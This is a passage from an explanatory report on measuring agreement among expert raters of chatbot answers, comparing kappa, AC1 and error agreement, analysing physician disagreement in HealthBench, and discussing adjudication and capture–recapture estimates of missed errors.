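where q is the average share of sections that the raters flag. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula and notes that this term can never exceed 0.5. The reasoning is that raters guess only on the items they find hard, and that guessing is rare when one verdict dominates. At a flag rate of 6%, the formula implies guesses on about 23% of sections, half of which would match by luck. That makes p_e 11.28% and AC1 0.90.

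Agreement on the error class alone leaves out the sections that neither pharmacist flagged:

error agreement = 2 × sections both flagged ÷ (sections A flagged + sections B flagged)

This is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. When one pharmacist flags a section, there is a one in four chance the other flagged it too. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* points out that the formula is the same as F1, and that Hripcsak and Rothschild suggested it as a replacement for kappa in medicine.

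### Why the same flags look poor or excellent

Cohen's kappa and AC1 differ here only in their estimates of chance agreement, which are 88.72% for kappa and 11.28% for AC1. Most shared passes therefore count as considered judgements under AC1, but under kappa they count as what two raters would produce without looking at the content.

The assumption behind AC1, that chance agreement comes from random guessing, is too generous for fluent errors. A lay rater who approves the breakfast sentence in the alendronate answer does so because it sounds right, and the next lay rater will do the same. Raters who approve whatever reads well often agree without checking anything, and AC1 counts nearly all of that agreement as beyond chance.

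Error agreement is the most direct answer to the coordinator's question about fluent errors, because it estimates how often a second pharmacist would have flagged the same section. It doesn't correct for chance, but a correction is easy to add. Two people who each flagged 60 sections at random would share 3.6 of them on average, an error agreement of 6%. The corrected figure is (0.25 − 0.06) ÷ (1 − 0.06), or 0.20, which always equals Cohen's kappa in a table of this kind. Kappa is the useful figure for a programme that pays people to find rare errors, even when it is low and percent agreement is high, a combination statisticians call a paradox.

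The next table shows what happens if pharmacist B leaves and her replacement approves everything, and then if A stops flagging too.

| Measure | Each flags 60, 15 in common | A flags 60, B flags none | Neither flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0 | undefined |
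| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 | −0.03 | undefined |
| Error agreement | 25% | 0% | undefined |

Hiring a rater who never flags an error improves the first three measures. Two raters who flag nothing agree perfectly, even if they missed every error in the sample. The other three measures are then undefined, because they require dividing zero by zero.

Both situations occur in published work. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave the same verdict throughout. In *AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception in a game, every rater passed all 200 pieces of reasoning on one criterion, so kappa was undefined. The raters may have been right, but their agreement cannot show whether they would have noticed a failure.

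Error agreement does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms. If the 15 sections that both pharmacists flagged are the only ones with real errors, each pharmacist found them all and raised 45 false alarms. If all 105 flagged sections are wrong, each pharmacist missed at least 45 errors. The coordinator needs control items, or a check of the disputed sections, to tell which is closer to the truth.

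### Counting sections or whole answers

The unit that raters judge can change the result as much as the formula does. Suppose the 1,000 sections come from 200 answers of five sections each, and no answer has more than one flagged section. Counting by answer still gives 15 shared flags and 90 disagreements, but only 95 answers have no flag from either pharmacist. Percent agreement drops from 91% to 55%, the prevalence-adjusted kappa from 0.82 to 0.10, AC1 from 0.90 to 0.22 and Cohen's kappa from 0.20 to −0.07, while error agreement stays at 25%.

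Some answers contain several flags, so counting by answer can hide disagreement. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared a model grader with a human annotator on summaries of mental-health records. When the researchers scored whole summaries, errors were no longer rare and Cohen's kappa and AC1 stopped diverging. The grader flagged 18 summaries, and the annotator upheld at least one flag in 13 of them. In one summary, the grader reported 100 errors and the annotator upheld five, but the summary counts as an agreement because both found an error in it.

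A programme should therefore publish the counts behind its agreement figures, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. The number of shared flags matters as much as the sample size. With 100 sections instead of 1,000, each pharmacist would flag about six, and a second shared flag would raise error agreement from 17% to 33%.

### High agreement with no shared errors

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had three experts check labels that a language model had assigned to steps in AI agents' reasoning. Averaged over pairs of experts, percent agreement was 92.6%, the prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.853 and Cohen's kappa was 0.067. The researchers consider the adjusted kappa more informative because nearly all the labels were correct, and they conclude that the experts rarely disagreed.

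The experts rarely found errors, and they rarely agreed on the ones they found. One pair gave the same verdict on 98.8% of 415 labels, with a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.976 and a Cohen's kappa of −0.006. The two experts therefore disagreed on five labels and never both rejected the same one, so their agreement on errors was zero. The adjusted kappa supports the claim that the model seldom made errors that the experts noticed, but it is not evidence that the experts could recognise errors reliably.

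The validators for *RupeeBias* approved almost every translation into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The paper therefore leaves out Cohen's kappa and reports prevalence-adjusted values of 0.97 to 1.00. The value of 1.00, for whether the translation kept the meaning, does not show whether the validators read every word or only glanced at the page.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) is closer to the work of an expert rater programme, because its experts reviewed AI answers for hallucinations. Of 449 answers, 82 had more than one reviewer. Reviewers gave the same verdict on hallucinations for 74% of these, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was negative. If each of the 82 answers had exactly two reviewers, they disagreed on about 21, and kappa could be negative only if there was at most one answer in which both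 reviewers saw a hallucination. Error agreement would then be at most 9%. The paper gives more weight to AC1, which ranged from 0.83 for whether an answer's scope was appropriate to 0.29 for whether it was fit to publish. It describes the whole analysis as exploratory because so few answers had two reviewers.

When both verdicts are common, the choice of formula matters much less. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts agreed on 69% of the 129 facts they judged for precision, with a kappa of 0.52 and an AC1 of 0.55. Their percent agreement was lower than the hallucination reviewers', but their kappa was much higher.

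### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

The largest breakdown of expert disagreement about chatbot answers uses HealthBench, OpenAI's health test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians saw a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and recorded whether the response met it. Most cases (94.1%) had two physicians, and the rest had up to five. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

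Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to trace the variation in verdicts. In the model, each verdict depends on an overall average, separate adjustments for the physician and the criterion, and a remainder.

| Source | Share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder, which they attribute to the case | 81.8% |

The 81.8% remainder includes real differences between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no separate term for the case. If one response mentions an emergency number and another doesn't, two physicians can agree on both, and the difference still adds to the remainder. The published totals allow a rough correction. When raters choose between two verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs disagree. Weighted by pairs of physicians, that rate was about 22%,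 so the variance within cases was about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. About 60% of the variation is therefore disagreement over the same case, and a little over a quarter of the 81.8% probably reflects real differences between responses.

The totals also give approximate agreement figures. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and pairs disagreed on 22% of cases, so both physicians must have said "not met" on about 12%. Kappa is therefore about 0.38, and when one physician said "not met", a second agreed only about 52% of the time.

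Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Discarding the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians showed no detectable difference in disagreement when they worked within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

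Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had recorded in a separate consensus process whether the conversation contained uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open medical question. They have more difficulty agreeing when the user has not given the patient's age or other medications, perhaps because each physician assumes different details. A programme can include such details in its test questions, but this would make them less like the questions real users ask. The gain in agreement may also be modest, since these categories of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

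### Slips

An expert can know that alendronate should not be taken with food and still miss the sentence about taking it with breakfast. The HealthBench data cannot show how often this happens, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined slides of borderline breast tissue repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. This is a guess based on a different task, and the borderline slides were among the hardest to classify.

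Slips alone would not easily explain an error agreement of 25%. If all errors are equally easy to find, two raters who miss them independently and never raise false alarms will have an error agreement equal to their recall. At 25%, the two pharmacists would each have to miss three-quarters of the errors through inattention. Some of their disagreement probably comes from differences in knowledge or standards. Asking raters to judge some answers again, as in the checks for drift, would show how much of the disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent.

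### Unclear criteria

Raters can find the same fault and disagree about what to call it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), two fourth-year medical students with clinical experience sorted 500 pieces of a language model's faulty medical reasoning into three categories: wrong facts, broken logic from correct facts, and "overthinking", in which the model fails in a long chain of reasoning on a question it usually answers correctly. The students worked independently and reached a kappa of 0.61. They mostly disagreed about the boundary between wrong facts and broken logic.

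The breakfast sentence shows why that boundary is hard to draw. "Take it with breakfast, because food protects the stomach" is a false instruction, but an expert could also call it a true statement about other drugs that the model has wrongly applied to this one. Two experts who fully understand the mistake could therefore choose different categories. A rule in the guideline, such as "if the sentence would mislead a patient on its own, mark it as a wrong fact", would resolve the disagreement without further pharmacology training.

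Liu's kappa of 0.61 is far higher than the 0.067 of Ríos-García and colleagues, but the two studies measured agreement on different tasks. Liu's students knew that every answer was wrong and could see the correct one. Liu also balanced the sample across the three categories, so no category could dominate as "correct" did in the other study. A kappa for sorting known errors does not measure how well the same students would find errors among hundreds of correct statements.

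### Strict and mild raters

Some raters give lower marks than their colleagues whatever the quality of the answer, a tendency that psychometricians call severity. If a strict pharmacist rates most of one model's answers, that model will look worse than it is. Other raters avoid both ends of the scale, a tendency called centrality.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, show how to adjust for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It relates the chance of each grade to four quantities:

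log(chance of grade k ÷ chance of grade k − 1) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for grade k

The thresholds can differ between raters, so the statistical model can also detect centrality. If a rater of average severity, choosing between 3 and 4 for an answer, is equally likely to give either, a rater one unit more severe would choose 4 only about 27% of the time. The statistical model estimates all these quantities together, so the ratings have to overlap. If one pharmacist rates only the answers of language model X and another rates only those of language model Y, no calculation can distinguish a strict rater from a bad language model.

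Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the method to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected on summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. When two raters scored the same summary, they agreed least on coherence (weighted kappa 0.31) and most on factual accuracy (0.50). Weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. Three raters tended to be strict and three lenient. One of the strict raters also kept unusually close to the middle of the scale.

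T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, but after the adjustment two models trained on human feedback ranked first, above even the summaries written by people. Differences in rater severity may not fully explain this change, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a strict rater would have lowered every system's marks. The researchers also fitted the statistical model to each system separately, because a version that included them all could not be estimated, and scores from separate fits are harder to compare. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

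In HealthBench, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so adjusting for how strict each physician was would change little. The share may be low because yes-or-no criteria leave less room for personal standards than a seven-point scale does.

A pharmacist who catches fluent errors that her colleagues miss will give lower marks than they do. A severity model has no independent record of which answers are wrong, so it may attribute part of the difference to strictness and adjust her scores upwards. Programmes should compare each rater's severity with their recall and precision on control items before correcting anyone's ratings.

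### Questions with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreement remains even among careful raters with the same standards. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which one rater may consider several ratings correct. This can happen when the item lacks context or the criterion is not fully defined. For example, a reasonable pharmacist asked "Is this answer detailed enough for a patient?" might say yes for one patient and no for another.

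Most forms make the rater choose one option, which hides cases where the rater would accept more than one. Suppose that 50% of raters think only "yes" is right, 20% think only "no" is right, and 30% could defend either and pick at random. The form will record 65% "yes" and 35% "no". It would record the same result if 65% thought only "yes" was right and 35% thought only "no" was. But 80% of the first group consider "yes" acceptable, compared with 65% of the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal this difference unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options apply.

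Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every option they could defend, instead of forcing them to choose one. Another remedy is to add a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. They compared forced choices with full sets of options on 11 rating tasks, using eight language models as graders. The grader that agreed best with people's forced choices performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen with the full sets. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked best of the eight by the full sets and second worst by forced choices. The models are now old, but the rating form causes the loss of information, so it would affect any grader.

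Most fluent errors are unambiguously false. For example, patients should not take alendronate with breakfast, so a rater who approves advice to do so has made a mistake. Letting raters select both "true" and "false" for such claims would make it easy to avoid looking anything up. Multiple answers make more sense for ratings of severity, tone and level of detail.

### What a cut-off of 0.6 rests on

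Many researchers treat a kappa above about 0.6 as good enough. The number comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. The 0.61 cut-off is therefore a convention, with no evidence that ratings become safe to use at that value. Other scales label the same values differently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which a kappa of 0.28 for major depression counted as "questionable", which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

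The Landis and Koch labels are even less meaningful when applied to coefficients other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a set of personality disorder diagnoses with a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so agreement on the same diagnoses is "moderate" by one coefficient and "substantial" by the other. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1. In the opening example, an AC1 of 0.90 would make the two pharmacists' agreement "almost perfect", although three-quarters of each pharmacist's flags had no match.

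Sampling error can also move a result across a cut-off. If Liu's three categories were about equally common, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.61 would run from about 0.55 to 0.67. The same two students could easily have produced a "moderate" result on another 500 items.

A programme would do better to base its cut-off on how it will use the ratings. To compare models, it can average the ratings of several raters and work out how many it needs from the formula for the reliability of an average, given earlier for rating scales. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one rater, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes three raters when kappa is 0.61 but 16 when it is 0.20. To decide whether a particular answer is safe to publish, the programme needs to know how many errors a single reader is likely to miss, so it should set a minimum for recall on control items.

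## Settling disagreements and finding the errors everyone missed

If two pharmacists accept the sentence about breakfast in the alendronate answer and a third flags it, a majority vote marks the sentence as correct. Voting is more accurate than a single judgement only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about the item. Most raters miss most fluent errors, so the majority is usually wrong about them.

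Let r be the recall of each rater, and suppose that raters miss errors independently. Among three raters,

share of errors that at least two flag = 3 × r² × (1 − r) + r³

share of errors that at least one flags = 1 − (1 − r)³

First-pass raters in the study described below had a recall of about 21%. At that level, a majority vote of three raters catches 11% of errors, about half as many as one rater working alone, even though at least one of the three flags 51%. With five raters, the majority catches only 7%, while at least one flags 69%. Voting starts to help once recall exceeds 50%, and at 80% a majority of three catches 90%.

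Counting every flag means counting every false alarm too. Suppose 1,000 sections contain 100 errors, and each rater also flags three correct sections.

| Rule | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 21 | 3 |
| At least two of three raters | 11 | almost none |
| At least one of three raters | 51 | 9 |

Under the last rule, an adjudicator has to review only 60 of the 1,000 sections. If the adjudicator upholds 90% of the real errors and rejects 80% of the false alarms, the final list contains about 46 real errors and two false alarms.

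In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) report similar proportions for a language model that checks another model's answers. Their system answered 160 cardiology questions, compared each claim with European guidelines, and ran the whole process three times. Depending on how the system searched the guidelines, a single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 errors that a physician confirmed. Between 71% and 80% of the errors were flagged in at least one of the three runs, but only 27% to 34% in at least two. Each run apparently started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors that a run "missed" may not have been in that run's answers.

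Fewer than half of the system's flags were right, and it rewrote flagged claims without anyone reviewing them first. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in its final answers, the rewriting had introduced 17. A programme that collects every flag therefore has to check the flags before acting on them.

### What first-pass raters missed

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected flags from people and a model, then had adjudicators decide which flags were right. They used 541 chatbot answers to questions a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Three language models wrote the answers, and the researchers had told the models to insert a factual error into 140 of the answers.

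The 20 first-pass raters were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They scored the accuracy of each whole answer from 1 to 3, then judged each section of it separately, with sections divided at line breaks. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that had at least two raters, all of whom thought the section made a factual claim. Raters disagreed about errors in 402 of these sections. They agreed on the rest, but they all saw an error in only six.

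The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections. They told it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. They sent 834 sections to adjudication.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass raters disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 saw an error | 389 |
| The researchers had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
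| First-pass raters saw an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Both medical experts and fact-checkers adjudicated every section. The medical experts were 21 general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, who answered from what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers, paid about $30 an hour, had to look for a trustworthy source and quote it. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

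The researchers used these decisions to score the first-pass raters and GPT-5.

| Standard | First-pass recall | First-pass precision | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels on which all first-pass raters agreed | – | – | 83% | 2% |
| With medical experts' decisions | 21% | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 20% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-5's precision rose from 2% to 90% without any change in its output. Before adjudication, every section that it flagged and the raters had passed counted as a false alarm. A developer who trusted the raters' shared verdicts would have rejected GPT-5 as useless. (The 83% in the same row means five errors out of six.)

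Recall was low in all three groups of first-pass raters. Measured against the medical experts' decisions, it was 37% for AI researchers, 22% for students and 12% for medical experts. The figures were almost the same against the fact-checkers' decisions. The experts may have done worst because they could rely on memory, whereas the other raters had to find at least one source for each answer. The groups judged different sections, which were not randomly assigned, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is no evidence that a medical qualification makes up for not checking.

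Whole-answer scores were a poor guide to the errors in individual sections. The correlation between an answer's average accuracy score and the share of its sections with an error was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match between lower scores and more errors. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible score had an error in at least one section. Answers with only one or two sections, all containing errors, were most often scored "accurate".

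### How firm the adjudicated labels are

The adjudicators often disagreed. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 81%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, and the published counts give an alpha of about 0.15. Most verdicts were that a section contained an error, so alpha was low because the adjudicators disagreed about which sections were correct. When one medical expert found an error, the other agreed about 89% of the time, but when one cleared a section, the other also cleared it only about 15% of the time. One adjudicator's decision to clear a section is therefore weak evidence that the section is correct.

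Earlier comments also influenced the verdicts. In one case, a chatbot listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert passed the section, then read GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis does not usually have this effect, and wrote "I was initially wrong". Adjudication should work this way, but a convincing comment that is wrong can also sway an expert.

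Before reading any comments, medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgements, saw none in 22% and wanted to do research in 12%. Those who had not found an error then read the comments and judged the section again, which raised the share of judgements finding an error by another 20%. However, the instructions on the form were to answer "assuming the comments are correct". Following that instruction means judging whether the alleged fault would count as an error, not whether it exists. The 65% figure is more reliable, although the experts already knew that some reviewer had objected, and it is high enough to show that first-pass raters had missed many errors.

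Some of the missed errors were outside the first-pass raters' task. Under the guidelines, these raters did not have to check references, whereas the medical adjudicators could count an invented publication as a minor error. Of the sections in which medical experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. This broader definition of an error lowers the measured recall, but it does not explain all the missed errors, because in 35% of their initial judgements the experts found an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

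The choice of sections, by contrast, could make the 21% recall figure too high. If the raters and GPT-5 all passed a section, no adjudicator saw it unless the researchers had asked for an error in that answer. Any errors in those unseen sections are missing from the denominator.

GPT-5 also had an advantage because its own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. To measure this, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each and scored the new flags without further adjudication. Typical recall was 59% to 74%, depending on the model and the standard, and precision was 81% to 83%. Both were below most of GPT-5's original figures, but recall was still about three times that of a first-pass rater. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that no adjudicator had seen.

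The researchers also checked for the same gaps in *MedExpert*, a published set of expert-marked chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They gave medical experts 124 sections on which GPT-5 and the published labels differed. In 65 of these, only GPT-5 had flagged an error, and the experts upheld 51 (78%). One answer had said that bleeding after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, was normal. Another error was trivial, a claim that the patient's feet go in stirrups during the procedure. *MedExpert* focused on errors that could cause clinical harm, so its annotators may have left out some of these errors on purpose.

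In the other 59 sections, the published labels marked an error that GPT-5 had not reported. Expert adjudicators upheld only 32 of these errors and rejected nearly half, which is a reason to review flags even when a specialist made them.

### Ways to settle a dispute

Asking a third expert to settle a disagreement between two raters is just another majority vote if the expert does not know what one of them flagged. With a recall of 21%, the expert would miss about four out of five real errors that only one of the first two raters had found.

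The adjudicator therefore needs to know which statement is in dispute and, usually, what the objection is. Checking one claim is much easier than searching a whole answer for mistakes. To limit the influence of the objection, a programme can record the adjudicator's verdict before and after they read it, as Cecil and Freedman did. In the second verdict, the adjudicator should say whether the objection is correct.

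Coordinators can also plant false error marks to find adjudicators who accept too much. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts with errors already marked, and asked them to correct the marks and add any that were missing. In one document per language pair, the researchers had also marked random words as major errors. The translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few translators accounted for much of the unchanged share, including one who left 79% of the false marks in place. If that translator were a programme's only adjudicator, most of the raters' false marks would be recorded as errors.

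Discussion can settle a dispute when one rater can show the other the error, but raters also need a rule for when neither gives way. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote. Two of the researchers judged 141 news summaries on which the published label and two model graders had not all agreed. They first worked separately, agreeing on 88% of summaries from one dataset and 83% from another, and then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they took the majority of five labels: their own two, the published label and the two models' labels.

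In such a deadlock, the researchers' votes cancel out, and the two models' votes decide the case whenever the models agree. The graders that the exercise was meant to test therefore settle the hardest cases. The researchers had also read the models' explanations before judging. Where both models contradicted the published label, the final decision favoured the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. The models may well have been right, but no comparison group judged the summaries without the explanations, so we cannot tell how much the explanations swayed the result.

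Searching for evidence is often the best way to settle a factual dispute, and it may not need an expensive specialist. For example, anyone can check the patient leaflet for alendronate to see whether to take it with breakfast. Searching works less well when nothing turns up. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and marked it as fabricated. The medical expert accepted the statement because some patients do have this complication. The page the fact-checker quoted listed the most common symptoms, so it could have left out a real but rarer one.

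Adjudicators can agree that a section is wrong while disagreeing about the facts. One answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker found a hospital document that said many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than their peers, while the medical expert thought that many children did need two to three times the usual amount. Both marked the section as wrong, partly because it had other faults. The dataset records this as agreement, even though it doesn't settle how much a parent should feed a child with the disease. Adjudicators should settle each disputed claim separately.

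A programme can also leave a dispute unresolved and keep every verdict in the data. Cecil and Freedman did this in their analysis of whole-answer scores, where they counted a section as one-third wrong if one of three adjudicators saw an error. When they calculated recall and precision, they left out sections on which adjudicators of the same kind disagreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes some of the cases that raters and model graders find hardest.

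Reporting the fraction of experts who gave each rating suits questions on which they can reasonably differ, such as how urgently a symptom needs attention, but not matters of fact. If the evidence does not settle a factual dispute and the answer is about to go to patients, the safest course is to remove the claim.

### Estimating the errors nobody flagged

Adjudication cannot correct an error that nobody has flagged, but the overlap between the errors raters flag gives a rough idea of how many remain unflagged. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks and releases a batch of fish, then later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the idea to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on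 waterfowl in 1930, and note that it applies whenever two people search for the same things.

The two pharmacists in the previous section each flagged 60 sections, with 15 in common. If an adjudicator confirmed every flag, then pharmacist B found 15 of the 60 errors that A found, which suggests that B's recall is 25%. B's 60 errors would then be a quarter of the total, so there would be 240 errors in all.

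total errors = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 60 × 60 ÷ 15 = 240

Together the pharmacists found 105 different errors out of an estimated 240, so about 135 remain that neither saw. The estimated total is imprecise because it depends on only 15 errors that both found. Five more shared errors would reduce it to 180, and five fewer would raise it to 360. Webster and Kemp show that widely used versions of the formula often give totals that are too small.

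A more serious problem for fluent errors is that the formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 300 errors, and each pharmacist has a 30% chance of finding each of the 150 easier ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 150 harder ones.

| | Number | Found by each pharmacist | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier errors | 150 | 45 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
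| Harder errors | 150 | 15 | 1.5 | 121.5 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 15 | 195 |

The pharmacists' counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives 240, although the true total is 300. The errors they both found are mostly easy ones, which makes both pharmacists look better at finding errors than they are. If both pharmacists believe a mistake, neither counts it, so another 100 such mistakes would leave the estimate at 240.

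Other departures from the assumptions make the estimate too high. If one rater concentrates on doses and the other on references, they will find few of the same errors even if each does the job well. False alarms also raise the estimate because raters seldom flag the same ones. If only 45 of each pharmacist's flags were real, including the 15 shared ones, the estimate would be 135 instead of 240. Adjudicators should therefore check the flags before anyone applies the formula.

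The capture–recapture estimate also depends on what counts as the same error. In *Real-World Summarization*, two people's marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.34 under a lenient matching rule and 0.20 under a strict one. The estimated total from these marks would be about 70% higher under the strict rule. Counting sections or separate claims avoids most of this problem.

### Whether anyone has used it on language models

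Researchers have long used capture–recapture to look for human mistakes. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that it has been used to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs the number of defects that each of two inspectors found alone and the number that both found. A rater programme should therefore keep each person's original flags as well as the adjudicated list. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses a related method to estimate how many errors crowd workers leave in a dataset. Ecologists developed that method to estimate the number of unseen species.

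No published study appears to have used capture–recapture to estimate how many errors human raters missed in language models' answers. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) applies the same family of formulas to machine-written text, but to score how closely it resembles reference texts. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) comes closer by applying the method to faults that an AI auditor found. None of those faults turned up twice, so the basic formula would divide by zero. The data also came from one person's work with AI tools, with no independent human raters.

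Cecil and Freedman's published counts allow a rough test of the formula. On average, each of two first-pass raters flagged about 137 of the 1,741 sections, and both flagged about 29 of the same ones. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 650 sections with errors, which is between the 596 that the fact-checkers found and the 692 that the medical experts found.

The close match is partly luck. By the medical experts' standard, 13% of the raters' flags were false alarms. Removing them lowers the estimate to about 490, if all the shared flags were right. We would expect an estimate below the adjudicators' counts if some errors are hard for everyone to find, although the broader definition of error at adjudication also adds to the gap. Even so, the researchers could have seen from the overlap, before any adjudication, that a typical rater was missing most of the errors.

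Another route to the total is to divide by recall on control items, as in the correction for drift. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) also allows for the false alarms of an automatic detector, with the formula

estimated errors = number flagged × precision ÷ recall

A programme can apply the same formula to human raters. In this section's first example, one rater flagged 24 sections with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 21%, from which the formula gives the correct total of 100 errors.

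### Checking a sample of what everyone passed

The most direct test is to take a random sample of passed items and check them again. Masimov and colleagues gave a physician 100 claims that their system had accepted, without showing the system's verdicts. The sample included all 11 claims that a second model disputed, out of 300 accepted claims that it had checked, and 89 of the other 289. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, but only two of the rest. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives

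(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Simply counting five errors in 100 claims would have overstated the rate, because the sample contained far more disputed claims than usual. All five errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170. One physician made all the judgements, so the 3.2% leaves out any errors that the physician missed too.

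A programme can also have someone review complete answers a second time. Riley and colleagues found that this mostly uncovers errors the first reading missed. Translators who reviewed their own work, without being told it was theirs, added marks equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. They deleted only about 10% of their earlier marks. Translators who reviewed someone else's work added 59% and 55% for the same language pairs, and deleted 25% and 21%.

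Translators added many marks when they reviewed their own work, which suggests that many misses were slips, since they already had the knowledge to spot these errors. When two separate groups reviewed the same texts, the F1 between their marks rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German, so the extra marks were not just noise. The improvement is modest, and it comes from news translations, where the original text is always available.

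A coordinator could test the capture–recapture estimate for the two pharmacists by drawing 100 of the 895 sections that neither of them flagged. If there are 240 errors in total, with no more than one in each section, the sample should contain about 15; if there are 300, about 22. But a reviewer with the pharmacists' apparent recall of 25% would find only about four of the 15 and might conclude that the pharmacists had missed few errors. The reviewer therefore needs enough time to look up a source for every claim in the sample.

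## Using language models to help or replace expert raters

A pharmacist would need ten hours to check 100 sections that earlier raters approved, if each section makes two claims and each claim takes three minutes to look up. A language model can go through the same sections in minutes. How much of the pharmacist's work it can take over depends on which of three roles it has.

| Role of the model | What the expert does | How the breakfast error could escape |
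|---|---|---|
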